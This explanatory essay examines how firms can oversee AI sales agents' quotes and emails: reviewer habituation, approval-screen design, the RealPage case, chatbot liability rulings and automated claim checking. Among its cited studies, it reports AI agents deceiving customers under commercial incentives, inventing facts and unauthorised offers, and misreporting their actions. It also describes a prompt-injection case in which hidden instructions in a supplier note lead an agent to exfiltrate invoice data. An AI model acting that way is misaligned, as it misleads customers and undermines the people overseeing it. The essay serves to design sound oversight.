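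Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The changes weren't getting smaller, so reviewers weren't simply receiving easier work. For 343 reviewers, the researchers estimated separately how approval varied with the number of earlier reviews and with the date, and found that it rose with experience but hardly changed with the date. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. In January, they approved 37.8% of changes written by people in the same projects and 30.7% of the agents' changes. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents.

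However, nobody measured whether the agents' code improved. All four of the main agents were updated during 2025, so the comparison with human-written changes can't rule out better code as the reason approval rose. The result for reviewer experience is some evidence against this explanation, because better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have received better work because they learned which jobs to give an agent.

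The fall in comments is doubtful evidence of habituation, because a reviewer who reads every line of a better change also finds less to comment on. Yu and colleagues think it does point to habituation, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the agent would still have inspected the code as closely. The median time from a change's arrival to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it may reflect a backlog rather than slower reading.

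Habituation probably explains some of the rise, but how much can't be measured from these data. The study is useful as a guide to sales because it covers real work over several months, with the same people repeatedly judging agents' proposals. However, it includes no equivalent of a sales quota, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change more easily than a sales director can withdraw a signed quote.

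### Habituation or a better agent

Approvers are right to approve more often when an agent makes fewer mistakes. In the invented firm's break-even calculation, reviewing 50-seat quotes for wrong volume discounts saves money only if more than one in 150 is wrong. If the agent's error rate fell from one in 50 to one in 200, the firm should stop sending 50-seat quotes to a person but keep reviewing 200-seat quotes.

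The firm should make that decision itself by changing the trigger. If approvers start skimming instead, the log will list quotes as reviewed when they were barely read, and approvers may skim the 200-seat quotes too.

If a firm's approval rate rises to 97% after a year, the sales director can't tell from the rate alone whether the agent has improved or the approvers are tired.

| Per week | At the start | After a year, if the agent has improved | After a year, if approvers have habituated |
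|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong drafts from the agent | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong quotes stopped | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound quotes refused | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Approval rate | 94.8% | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong quotes sent to customers | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The director would see the same approval rate and the same number of caught errors in both cases, but two wrong quotes a week would reach customers in one case and seven in the other.

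To tell the cases apart, the firm needs to know what share of the agent's drafts are wrong before approval. Suppose a careful reviewer who doesn't work on the normal queue checks 65 randomly chosen drafts a week and finds every error. After 12 weeks, she would have found about 16 wrong drafts if the agent hadn't changed, and about 8 if it had improved as much as in the table. The firm could also plant errors in the normal queue to measure what share of them approvers catch.

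The timing of the change is weaker evidence. If the approval rate jumps for everyone in the week the firm installs a new version of the agent, the agent is the more likely cause. If each person's rate rises gradually as they approve more quotes, habituation is more likely. The firm can also give the same quotes to a long-serving approver and a new one. If the long-serving approver accepts more of the wrong quotes, experience hasn't made her better at judging them.

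When an agent improves, its approvers have fewer errors to find, and they may catch a smaller share of them. If the agent went from drafting ten wrong quotes a week to five, but the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, four wrong quotes would still reach customers every week, the same number as before.

### Rejecting sound proposals

People also reject good advice, as the managers at Zara did with clearance prices. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, patient information that the AI lacked, or both. The patient information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

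The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions and their own judgements as independent evidence. A sales manager could make the second mistake if she and the agent had both used the same note about a customer's tight budget. If she favours a discount and the agent recommends one, she may feel that her opinion has been confirmed, although both are based on the same note.

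Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person with AI advice. This fits the simulated split at the metals seller but applies less well to approval, because a manager checking a volume discount can look up the answer, while the radiologists had to judge uncertain cases.

Most participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment also rejected a correct figure from a table in a BlackBerry report. Recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. A new approver could easily make the same mistake with a quote that follows an unusual but valid contract.

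Telling approvers to be more suspicious may therefore make them refuse more sound proposals as well as more wrong ones. If the invented firm's approvers wrongly refused 8% of sound quotes instead of 4%, they would send back about 20 more sound quotes a week, at a cost of about $1,000. Stopping one more wrong discount on 200 seats each week would save more than that, but stopping one on 10 seats would save only $600.

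## Designing the approval screen

A better screen might help an approver find the volume tier when telling her to be more careful doesn't. A firm can change what the screen shows, where each statement comes from, what the approver sees first and how much work each button takes.

### Four screens for the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of asking a person to approve an AI agent's next step. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the auditor to receive files and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent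 made the file. The 22% discount for 200 seats looks harmless in the same way.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first screen, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's instructions and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

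| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| History assembled into a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The advantage of assembling those facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that assembling them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They describe the analysis as exploratory because they didn't register it in advance.

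People refused more sound requests on the fuller screens, which matters more in sales because most quotes are sound. If the invented firm's approvers behaved like these volunteers on its 500 weekly quotes, moving from the plain prompt to the assembled screen would stop about three more of the ten bad quotes. Approvers would also refuse about 29 more sound ones. At $50 for each false refusal and $90 an hour for the extra reading time, the change would cost about $1,640 a week. It would pay for itself if an average error cost more than about $530. The real figure could be quite different, because only one in 50 of the firm's quotes is bad, while half the requests the volunteers saw were bad.

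The assembled screen didn't help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the assembled screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for these cases. For a renewal price that depends on a merger, an old contract and last year's credit, the screen may similarly need to show a short calculation, line by line.

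### Facts from records

The assembled screen took its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions and never from the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found good reasons for this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, read in the agent's log that all three items were in the cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two.

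Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. A quoting agent could also guess an installation fee that isn't on record, and the guess would look like any other number on the quote.

The invented firm's screen should therefore take the seat count from the customer's request and the tier from the price table, with a link to each source. It should label any figure the agent estimated. If the software can't find a fact, it should show that the fact is missing rather than leave out the line. The screen must also show the exact quote that will go out, and any change to the quote after approval should cancel the approval.

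### Faster checking and false confidence

Even a well-organised display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of the agent's work with 12 people, who judged whether its answers were correct. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between designs, so this ranking is only suggestive.

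People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A manager might think the same if her screen listed the steps "read request, checked customer record, applied volume discount", but that list gives her no way to tell if the discount is wrong.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's steps and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each used both this display and the old one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

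The researchers think the green check marks may have contributed. They had placed the marks by hand to match the agent's account, so a requirement still got a check mark when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to verify the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

In the four-screen study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the assembled screen than with the log, possibly because the screen's statements were always correct and left the verdict to the reader. A firm's software won't always be correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. They recommend studying whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

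The "within policy" label on the 200-seat quote has the same weakness as the green check marks, because it refers only to the manager's discount limit. A more accurate label would be "below your 25% limit; volume tier not checked".

### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation helps an approver if it makes the proposal easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reviews some experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced this overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

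A useful explanation of a discount includes a specific fact that the manager can use to check whether the discount is wrong. "Volume discount" is a poor explanation because she still has to find the order size and the price table. "22%, because orders of 250 seats or more qualify" is better because she can quickly compare 250 with the 200 seats on the quote and see that the order doesn't qualify.

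Discretionary discounts are harder to explain this way. If the agent proposes 8% off "because the customer has renewed four times", the manager can confirm the renewals but not whether they justify 8%. The screen could show the discounts the firm gave its last ten customers of similar size and history. This would also make unequal loyalty discounts easier to notice.

Explanations also take time to read. At 250 words a minute, reading a 150-word explanation on each of 225 quotes would take more than two of the approvers' 30 weekly hours.

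An agent can also express doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording. In a quote, naming the doubtful item, such as an installation fee with no source, is more useful than a general statement of uncertainty because the approver then knows where to look.

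### Pricing before seeing the proposal

An approver can decide on her own price before seeing the agent's, to avoid anchoring on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on a nutrition task with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong.

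Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick judgements and push people to think.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it in 64% of choices if they saw its suggestion immediately and in 48% under the three forcing designs. They chose correctly 8% of the time without forcing and 27% with it. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting.

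Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. People probably lost about as much accuracy on correct suggestions as they gained on wrong ones. Forcing could therefore be a poor choice for a deal desk where 49 of every 50 quotes are sound, unless a missed error does far more harm than a false refusal. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing, on average.

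Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

A stricter arrangement keeps the person's judgement and the AI's separate throughout. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI each decide independently, and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except where human accuracy was no better than a coin flip. People who disagreed with correct advice stuck with their own answer too often, whereas the tiebreaker frequently sided with the AI when it was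 right. The salespeople at the metals seller also tended to keep their own prices after they saw the model's.

A sales department would have to adapt this method, because two people pricing a 900-seat order will rarely choose exactly the same figure. It could treat prices within 3% of each other as agreement and send orders with a larger gap to a second approver, who would price them without seeing either figure. The firm would then use whichever of the first two prices was closer to the second approver's.

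Pricing first takes time, though Buçinca and colleagues don't report how much. Suppose it adds four minutes to the invented firm's eight-minute review. The firm's approvers could then review 150 quotes a week instead of 225. If the riskiest 150 contained 6.5 of the ten errors, approvers would have to catch 74% of those errors instead of 60% to stop as many as before.

The screen should hide the agent's price until the approver has entered her own, but only for large or unusual quotes that need judgement. It would still show her the customer's request, costs and past purchases.

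### Buttons and automatic acceptance

The work needed to refuse a proposal can also affect the decision. In the emissions experiment, people who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures. The US Justice Department and several states raised similar concerns when they sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords. They sued mainly over RealPage's use of rival landlords' confidential data and the alignment of those landlords' rents, but their complaint also covers how landlords accept or decline the recommendations.

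The amended complaint in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products made it easy to accept a recommended rent and harder and slower to decline one. It also alleges that RealPage pushed landlords to adopt "auto-accept" settings, which approve recommendations without a person deciding on each one. RealPage's pricing advisors allegedly acted as a check on property managers to increase acceptance. When it announced the suit, the Justice Department said these advisors monitored landlords' compliance.

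RealPage disputes how others have described its software. Its lawyer blames "a great deal of misinformation" and claims that the company's past use of nonpublic data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, 2025).

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not prohibit landlords from rejecting or overriding a recommended price, or make it harder for them to do so. The settlement still allows automatic acceptance, but each landlord must set the conditions for it individually. The landlord must also choose any limits on price changes, which must apply equally to increases and decreases. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government may extend by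 up to 18 months.

RealPage agreed to follow these terms while the court considers them. In the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026), the government answered eight comments and continued to support the settlement. The terms suggest useful rules for a deal desk, although the case concerns competition between landlords and doesn't measure how much an awkward refusal button changes people's decisions.

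Refusing a quote should take no more clicks than approving it. The manager could pick a reason from a short list instead of writing one. She may also need a way to propose an alternative, which four of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted when the agent asked them to accept or reject an action. For the 200 seats, the alternative would be to send the quote at 12%. The software shouldn't preselect any button, because if it preselected the approve button, the manager could approve a quote just by pressing Enter.

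If the firm allows automatic approval, a named manager should choose the conditions for each type of quote rather than accept the vendor's settings. The conditions should catch quotes that are too high as well as too low. At the invented firm, a discount above 15% triggers a review, but an overcharge, such as 300 seats at 12% off instead of 22%, would pass without one. Requiring review of any quote that differs from the price table by more than a set limit would catch both errors.

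Bulk approval has the same effect as automatic acceptance if nobody reads the individual quotes, as with Zalando's batches of overrides. If 39 of 40 renewals had an 11% discount and one had 22%, a screen that sorted quotes by their difference from the expected price would put the 22% quote at the top. If the firm doesn't need anyone to read the others, it should send them automatically under a rule and record them as unreviewed rather than as approved by the manager.

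### The 200-seat quote on a new screen

The original screen shows "22% volume discount, within policy" above a total of $93,600. The manager can approve with one click, but refusing opens an empty box for a written justification. On the redesigned screen, she would see these lines from top to bottom.

| What the manager sees | Source |
|---|---|
| The customer asked for 200 seats | The customer's email, with the sentence highlighted |
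| 200 seats get 12% off; the 22% discount starts at 250 seats | The current price table, with a link to the row |
| At 22% off, this quote totals $93,600, which is $12,000 below the table price of $105,600 | The quoting software's calculation |
| No approved exception found | The firm's record of exceptions |
| Agent's reason: "volume discount" | The agent, hidden until the manager opens it |

The screen has three buttons below these lines: "Send at $105,600", "Return to salesperson" and "Approve $93,600 as an exception". The first two need one click. For the third, the approver must also enter the fact that justifies the exception, such as a rival's written offer. This makes approval slightly harder than refusal, but only because the quote departs from the price table. If the agent had proposed 12%, approving the quote would also take one click.

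A firm should make its volume tiers a hard limit, which would correct this quote before the manager saw it. She would still need the screen when a salesperson asked for 22% off to match a rival's offer. The screen would then show the rival's offer beside the $12,000, so she could judge whether keeping the customer was worth that much.

The screen should help the manager find omissions. It could list each of the customer's requests beside the matching line on the quote, so that if the quote omits installation, the space beside that request is blank. An AI that extracts the requests may miss installation too, so the manager also needs to see the customer's original message. The email sent to the customer with the quote needs a different layout, because its mistakes may be in the wording rather than in a price or quantity.

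The link to the customer's message also lets the approver catch errors in the firm's records. If a salesperson had mistakenly typed 250 seats into the customer database, a screen that relied on the database would show 250 beside the 250-seat tier, and the 22% discount would look correct.

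## Checking customer emails before they are sent

After the manager corrects the 200-seat quote to 12%, the agent drafts an email to go with it. A quote has a fixed place for each price and term, so a screen can show each one beside the rule it should follow. In an email, a mistake can be anywhere in a friendly paragraph, and a sentence that commits the firm to something looks much like those around it.

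Emails also outnumber quotes. Suppose the invented firm's agent writes 2,000 a week: 500 covering emails for quotes, 600 replies to customers and 900 routine messages such as meeting confirmations. Reading each one for two minutes would take about 67 hours. The approvers have 30 hours, and they need most of those for quotes. The firm also can't take back an email after sending it. It can send a correction, but the customer still has the original and may prefer it.

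### Kinds of error

| Error | Example in an email about the 200 seats | Where an approver could find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "It connects to your payroll system", when it doesn't | The product documentation |
| Unauthorised promise | "We'll give you a free month if setup runs late" | The quote and the policy on credits |
| Another customer's data | A price from a different company's quote | The customer number on the source record |
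| Wrong recipient | The email goes to someone who has left to join a rival | The current contact list |
| Misleading urgency | "This price ends on Friday", when the quote is valid all month | The quote's expiry date |
| Omitted condition | No mention that the contract renews automatically | The quote's terms |

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an agent that made several of these errors while handling an airline booking. The agent offered to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. It also offered the customer a $100 travel certificate for being a Silver member, though Silver members had no right to one, and invented a flight with a number, schedule and price. The benchmark still gave the agent full marks because the conversation ended before it changed anything in the database. A firm that checks only its agent's quotes could miss a bad email in the same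 way.

Commercial pressure can make AI models more likely to make false statements. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models as customer-service agents. The researchers first confirmed that a model knew what the customer was entitled to, such as a refund, then gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several of the eight kinds of service tested. In five of the eight, the most common false claims were misstatements of the company's policy.

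Telling an agent to be truthful may not stop it from deceiving customers. In simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to compete for customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, and deception appeared even when the instructions required the models to stay truthful. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending businesses in a simulation. It classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, though its definition also covered manipulation, including artificial urgency. The agents were writing to competitors and had no instructions about honesty, so the 12.6% is weak evidence of how often a firm's own agent would mislead customers.

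Agents can also misjudge who is writing to them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues that used messages sent from teenage patients' accounts, some of them written by someone else on the patient's behalf. GPT-4 recognised when someone else was writing 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases, but even a 0.5% rate would mean ten leaks a week for a firm sending 2,000 emails a week. The firm can prevent most of these leaks by giving the agent access to only one customer's records at a time.

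As with quotes, omissions are the hardest errors to notice by reading. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer can find a case missing from an AI-drafted document only by redoing the research. A covering email is easier to check for omissions because the quote already lists the conditions.

### Doctors and drafted messages

The closest experiment on whether people catch such errors comes from medicine, where AI now drafts replies to patients' online portal messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary-care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the replies.

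On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each one, so a single unusually hard case doesn't explain the average. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Sales approvers could catch more errors than the doctors did, because they can compare a covering email with the quote, while the doctors had to draw on medical knowledge. But they could also catch fewer. More than one in five of the doctors' drafts was wrong, and approvers, who see errors less often, are at greater risk of getting used to correct drafts and checking less carefully. The study was also a small simulation with no real patients, so a deal desk can't use its catch rate as an estimate of its own. It is still a good reason not to assume that experts who read every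 draft will find most of the errors.

Records from real use suggest which errors people notice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford Health Care, of which clinicians used 132. An AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The used drafts were less likely to contain the wrong patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting, but slightly more likely to have some omissions, such as failing to tell the patient when to seek urgent care.

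The evidence on omissions is weak. The increases were about one percentage point or less, and the drafts that were used contained only 36 errors, so one or two messages could account for the increases. The checker was also unreliable. Its error labels exactly matched a physician's on only half of 100 messages.

Approvers also change many drafts that contain no error. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-support system in which operators accepted about 51% of drafted messages, compared with 85% to 92% of other important actions, such as transferring a chat. The researchers traced 37% of all rejections to operators' preferences or optional steps. A sales manager who rewrites the greeting may not have checked the price, so a firm shouldn't treat frequent edits as a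 sign of careful review.

### Who is bound by an email

A wrong email can cost the firm money. The customer may claim that it lost money by relying on a false statement, even if the statement did not become part of a contract. The customer may also claim that the firm agreed to a term and must keep to it.

The best-known ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a false statement. After a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline's policy excluded requests made after the trip.

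The Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on a page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A firm therefore shouldn't rely on an attached quote to correct a misleading email, although a court might expect more care from a business buyer.

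The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages equalled the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare. Air Canada therefore paid as much as if it had kept the chatbot's promise, even though the tribunal didn't find that the promise was a contract. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never produced them, so it is unclear whether they would have protected it.

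A German court has since reached a similar result under a different law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two doctors who run a cosmetic-treatment company responsible for their chatbot's false claims about their specialist qualifications. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal. Under California's AB 316, a 2025 law, companies sued over harm from an AI system they used cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

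A Chinese court has considered whether an AI's promise is binding. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the judgment is final. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI cannot make legally binding expressions of intent by itself, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make them on the developer's behalf.

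That reasoning would probably not help the invented firm. If a manager approves an email that promises a price lock, the firm can hardly claim that nobody authorised the promise. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that even without her approval, the customer may argue that the chatbot appeared to have the firm's authority, that the firm gave up a right, or that the firm can't fairly go back on a statement the customer relied on. Many business contracts contain a clause stating that the signed document replaces all earlier promises. Such a clause may keep a price lock out of the contract, but depending on the law, the customer may still have a claim that the email misled them.

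A chatbot's mistake can hurt a company even without a court ruling. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) describes how BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, the amount he still owed on it. An employee later withdrew the offer. The dealership put the car's value closer to $20,000, according to Carscoops, but reinstated the original offer after CBC News got in touch. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding-software company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the false rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company's correction reached users.

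### Matching claims to sources

Software can compare an email with the firm's records before anyone reads it. A firm could set this up as follows:

1. Extract every price, quantity, date, product claim and promise from the draft. Ordinary code can find the numbers and dates. Promises need a language model, because "you won't see an increase before 2029" is a price lock that a search for "price lock" would miss.
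2. Match each claim to a particular field in the quote, price table, policy or customer record.
3. Check in the other direction too. The firm lists the conditions that a covering email must mention, and the software looks for each one.
4. Compare the recipient and attachments with the customer's record.
5. Block any email with a claim that has no source or contradicts one. The agent may remove the claim and try again, but it may not supply a source of its own.
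6. Send new commitments to someone who could approve the same term in a quote. If she agrees, the term goes into the quote first, and the email then describes it.
7. Let the remaining emails go out, and have a person read a random sample of them.

Software must check each number in an email against the specific field it is supposed to come from, because a correct number can be in the wrong place. BMW Toronto's $27,162.79 was a real figure from the customer's loan, so software that only searched his file for the number would have passed it. Comparing it with the dealership's purchase price would have exposed the error.

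Li and colleagues divided the work similarly. A language model extracted factual claims from the emails, and ordinary code checked them against the simulation's records. They had to exclude some claims about cash balances because the balances changed during the day, so an honest statement could differ from the recorded figure. In sales, stock levels and delivery dates change too, so the software should check them again just before sending an email.

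A language model is a poor choice for the matching itself. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in data taken from ten publications and asked a model to check the data. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and all 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and it cited page numbers for those 40. Newer models may do better, but checking whether two prices match doesn't require a language model.

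The agent will probably make fewer errors if it receives the facts directly. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no invented clinical details in 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The prompts had supplied all the clinical data. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), three AI tools answered questions from a collection of documents, and 12 of their 40 answers contained unsupported material. The tasks differed and the second sample was small, but it still seems sensible to give the agent the fields of the approved quote rather than a folder of contracts to search.

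The weak point is extraction, because if the model misses a promise, the email passes as though every claim in it had a source. Vague promises such as "we'll look after you at renewal" are easy to miss and don't match any field, so the firm should instruct the extractor to treat them as commitments. The firm should also test the extractor with emails that contain known promises.

### The covering email for 200 seats

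Suppose the corrected quote covers one year and is valid until 30 June. The contract renews automatically unless the customer cancels at least 60 days before it ends. The agent drafts this email:

> Thank you for asking about 200 seats. Our price is $528 a seat, or $105,600 for the first year, and we'll hold that price for three years. The offer is open until 30 June, but our prices go up next month, so it's best to sign this week.

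The software compares the email with the quote and the price table.

| Claim or condition | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seats at $528, $105,600 in total | The same figures in the quote | Match |
| The same price for three years | A one-year price and no price lock | New commitment |
| Open until 30 June | The same date in the quote | Match |
| Prices go up next month | No planned increase in the price table | No source |
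| Automatic renewal unless the customer gives 60 days' notice | A condition in the quote | Missing from the email |

The price lock could cost the firm more than the wrong volume discount. If the firm raises its list price by 5% a year and the customer renews all 200 seats twice at 12% off, each seat would cost $554.40 in the second year and $582.12 in the third without the lock. Holding the price at $528 would cost the firm $5,280 and then $10,824, or $16,104 in total. The manager's review of the quote couldn't have caught this, because the quote was correct.

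The software blocks the email and shows the manager the highlighted sentence, the one-year term from the quote and the estimated cost. Before she deletes the promise, she should find out where it came from. The agent may have invented it or found it in the salesperson's notes from a phone call. If the salesperson has already promised a price lock, deleting the sentence only delays the dispute with the customer.

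The deal desk can then decide whether to offer the lock, perhaps in return for a three-year contract. If it agrees, the quote changes and needs approval again. If it refuses, the salesperson tells the customer so before the customer signs, and the email goes out like this:

> Thank you for asking about 200 seats. Our price is $528 a seat, or $105,600 for the first year. The offer is open until 30 June. The contract renews automatically unless you cancel at least 60 days before it ends.

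### Full review, templates or sampling

Reading each email before it goes out suits messages that need judgement and could cost a lot, such as replies to complaints, negotiations and offers of compensation. A reviewer may notice that an apology admits more fault than the firm intended, which claim matching would miss. But the review takes time. The doctors' results also suggest that a reviewer who only reads the prose will miss many errors, so she should see the extracted claims beside the text.

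With a template, a person approves the wording once and software fills in the names, dates and prices. This suits frequent messages that hardly vary. If the agent can rewrite a template to make it sound more personal, it may send wording that nobody approved, so the firm should lock the text. A mistake in a template reaches every recipient, so a person should approve both the text and the list of recipients before the agent emails hundreds of potential customers.

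Checking a sample of emails after they are sent can reveal errors that the other checks miss, but it is too late to prevent harm to the customers who received them. It suits messages whose errors can be fixed with a correction, such as a wrong meeting time. The reviewer also needs to see what the agent did in the firm's systems. In tests of banking agents, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that agents almost never claimed to have done something they hadn't. Someone reading only the messages would have missed the more typical error, in which an agent processed a customer's late withdrawal from a credit agreement, then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired.

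The invented firm could divide its 2,000 weekly emails like this.

| Message | Emails a week | Check before sending | Sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting confirmations and other routine messages | 900 | Approved template | Small |
| Covering emails for standard quotes | 450 | Template for the terms, claim matching for the rest | Medium |
| Answers to questions about products and policy | 500 | Claim matching | Large |
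| Covering emails for quotes with an exception | 50 | Full review, together with the quote | None |
| Complaints, negotiations and requests for new terms | 100 | Full review | None |

At two minutes each, the 150 full reviews take five hours. If claim matching refers 5% of the 950 emails it checks to a person, that adds about an hour and a half. Reviewing 160 quotes would leave the approvers roughly nine hours, but they also need that time for random checks of routine quotes, so the firm would have to add hours or check fewer quotes.

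Later, the firm may want the agent to send more replies without review. In the system that Borovkov and colleagues describe, a second model learns from operators' past decisions to predict whether they would accept a message, and the software sends only messages that score above a threshold. The system handled 45% of support sessions without an operator and cut operators' working time by 39%, with no significant change in outcome quality. If the threshold were set for 90% acceptance, the example target they give, operators would have rejected up to one in ten of the messages sent without review. That may be tolerable if the objections are mostly about tone, but not if they are about prices. The second model also learns from operators' mistakes, so if they often approve unsupported promises, it will score such promises as acceptable. The firm should therefore keep matching claims to sources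 in every email, whatever its score.

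## Testing whether approvers catch errors

Price rules and claim matching leave the harder quotes and emails to human approvers, so the firm needs to know how many of the remaining errors they catch. Most sales software already reports how many quotes an approver accepts, but that number is of very little use for judging how many errors the approver catches.

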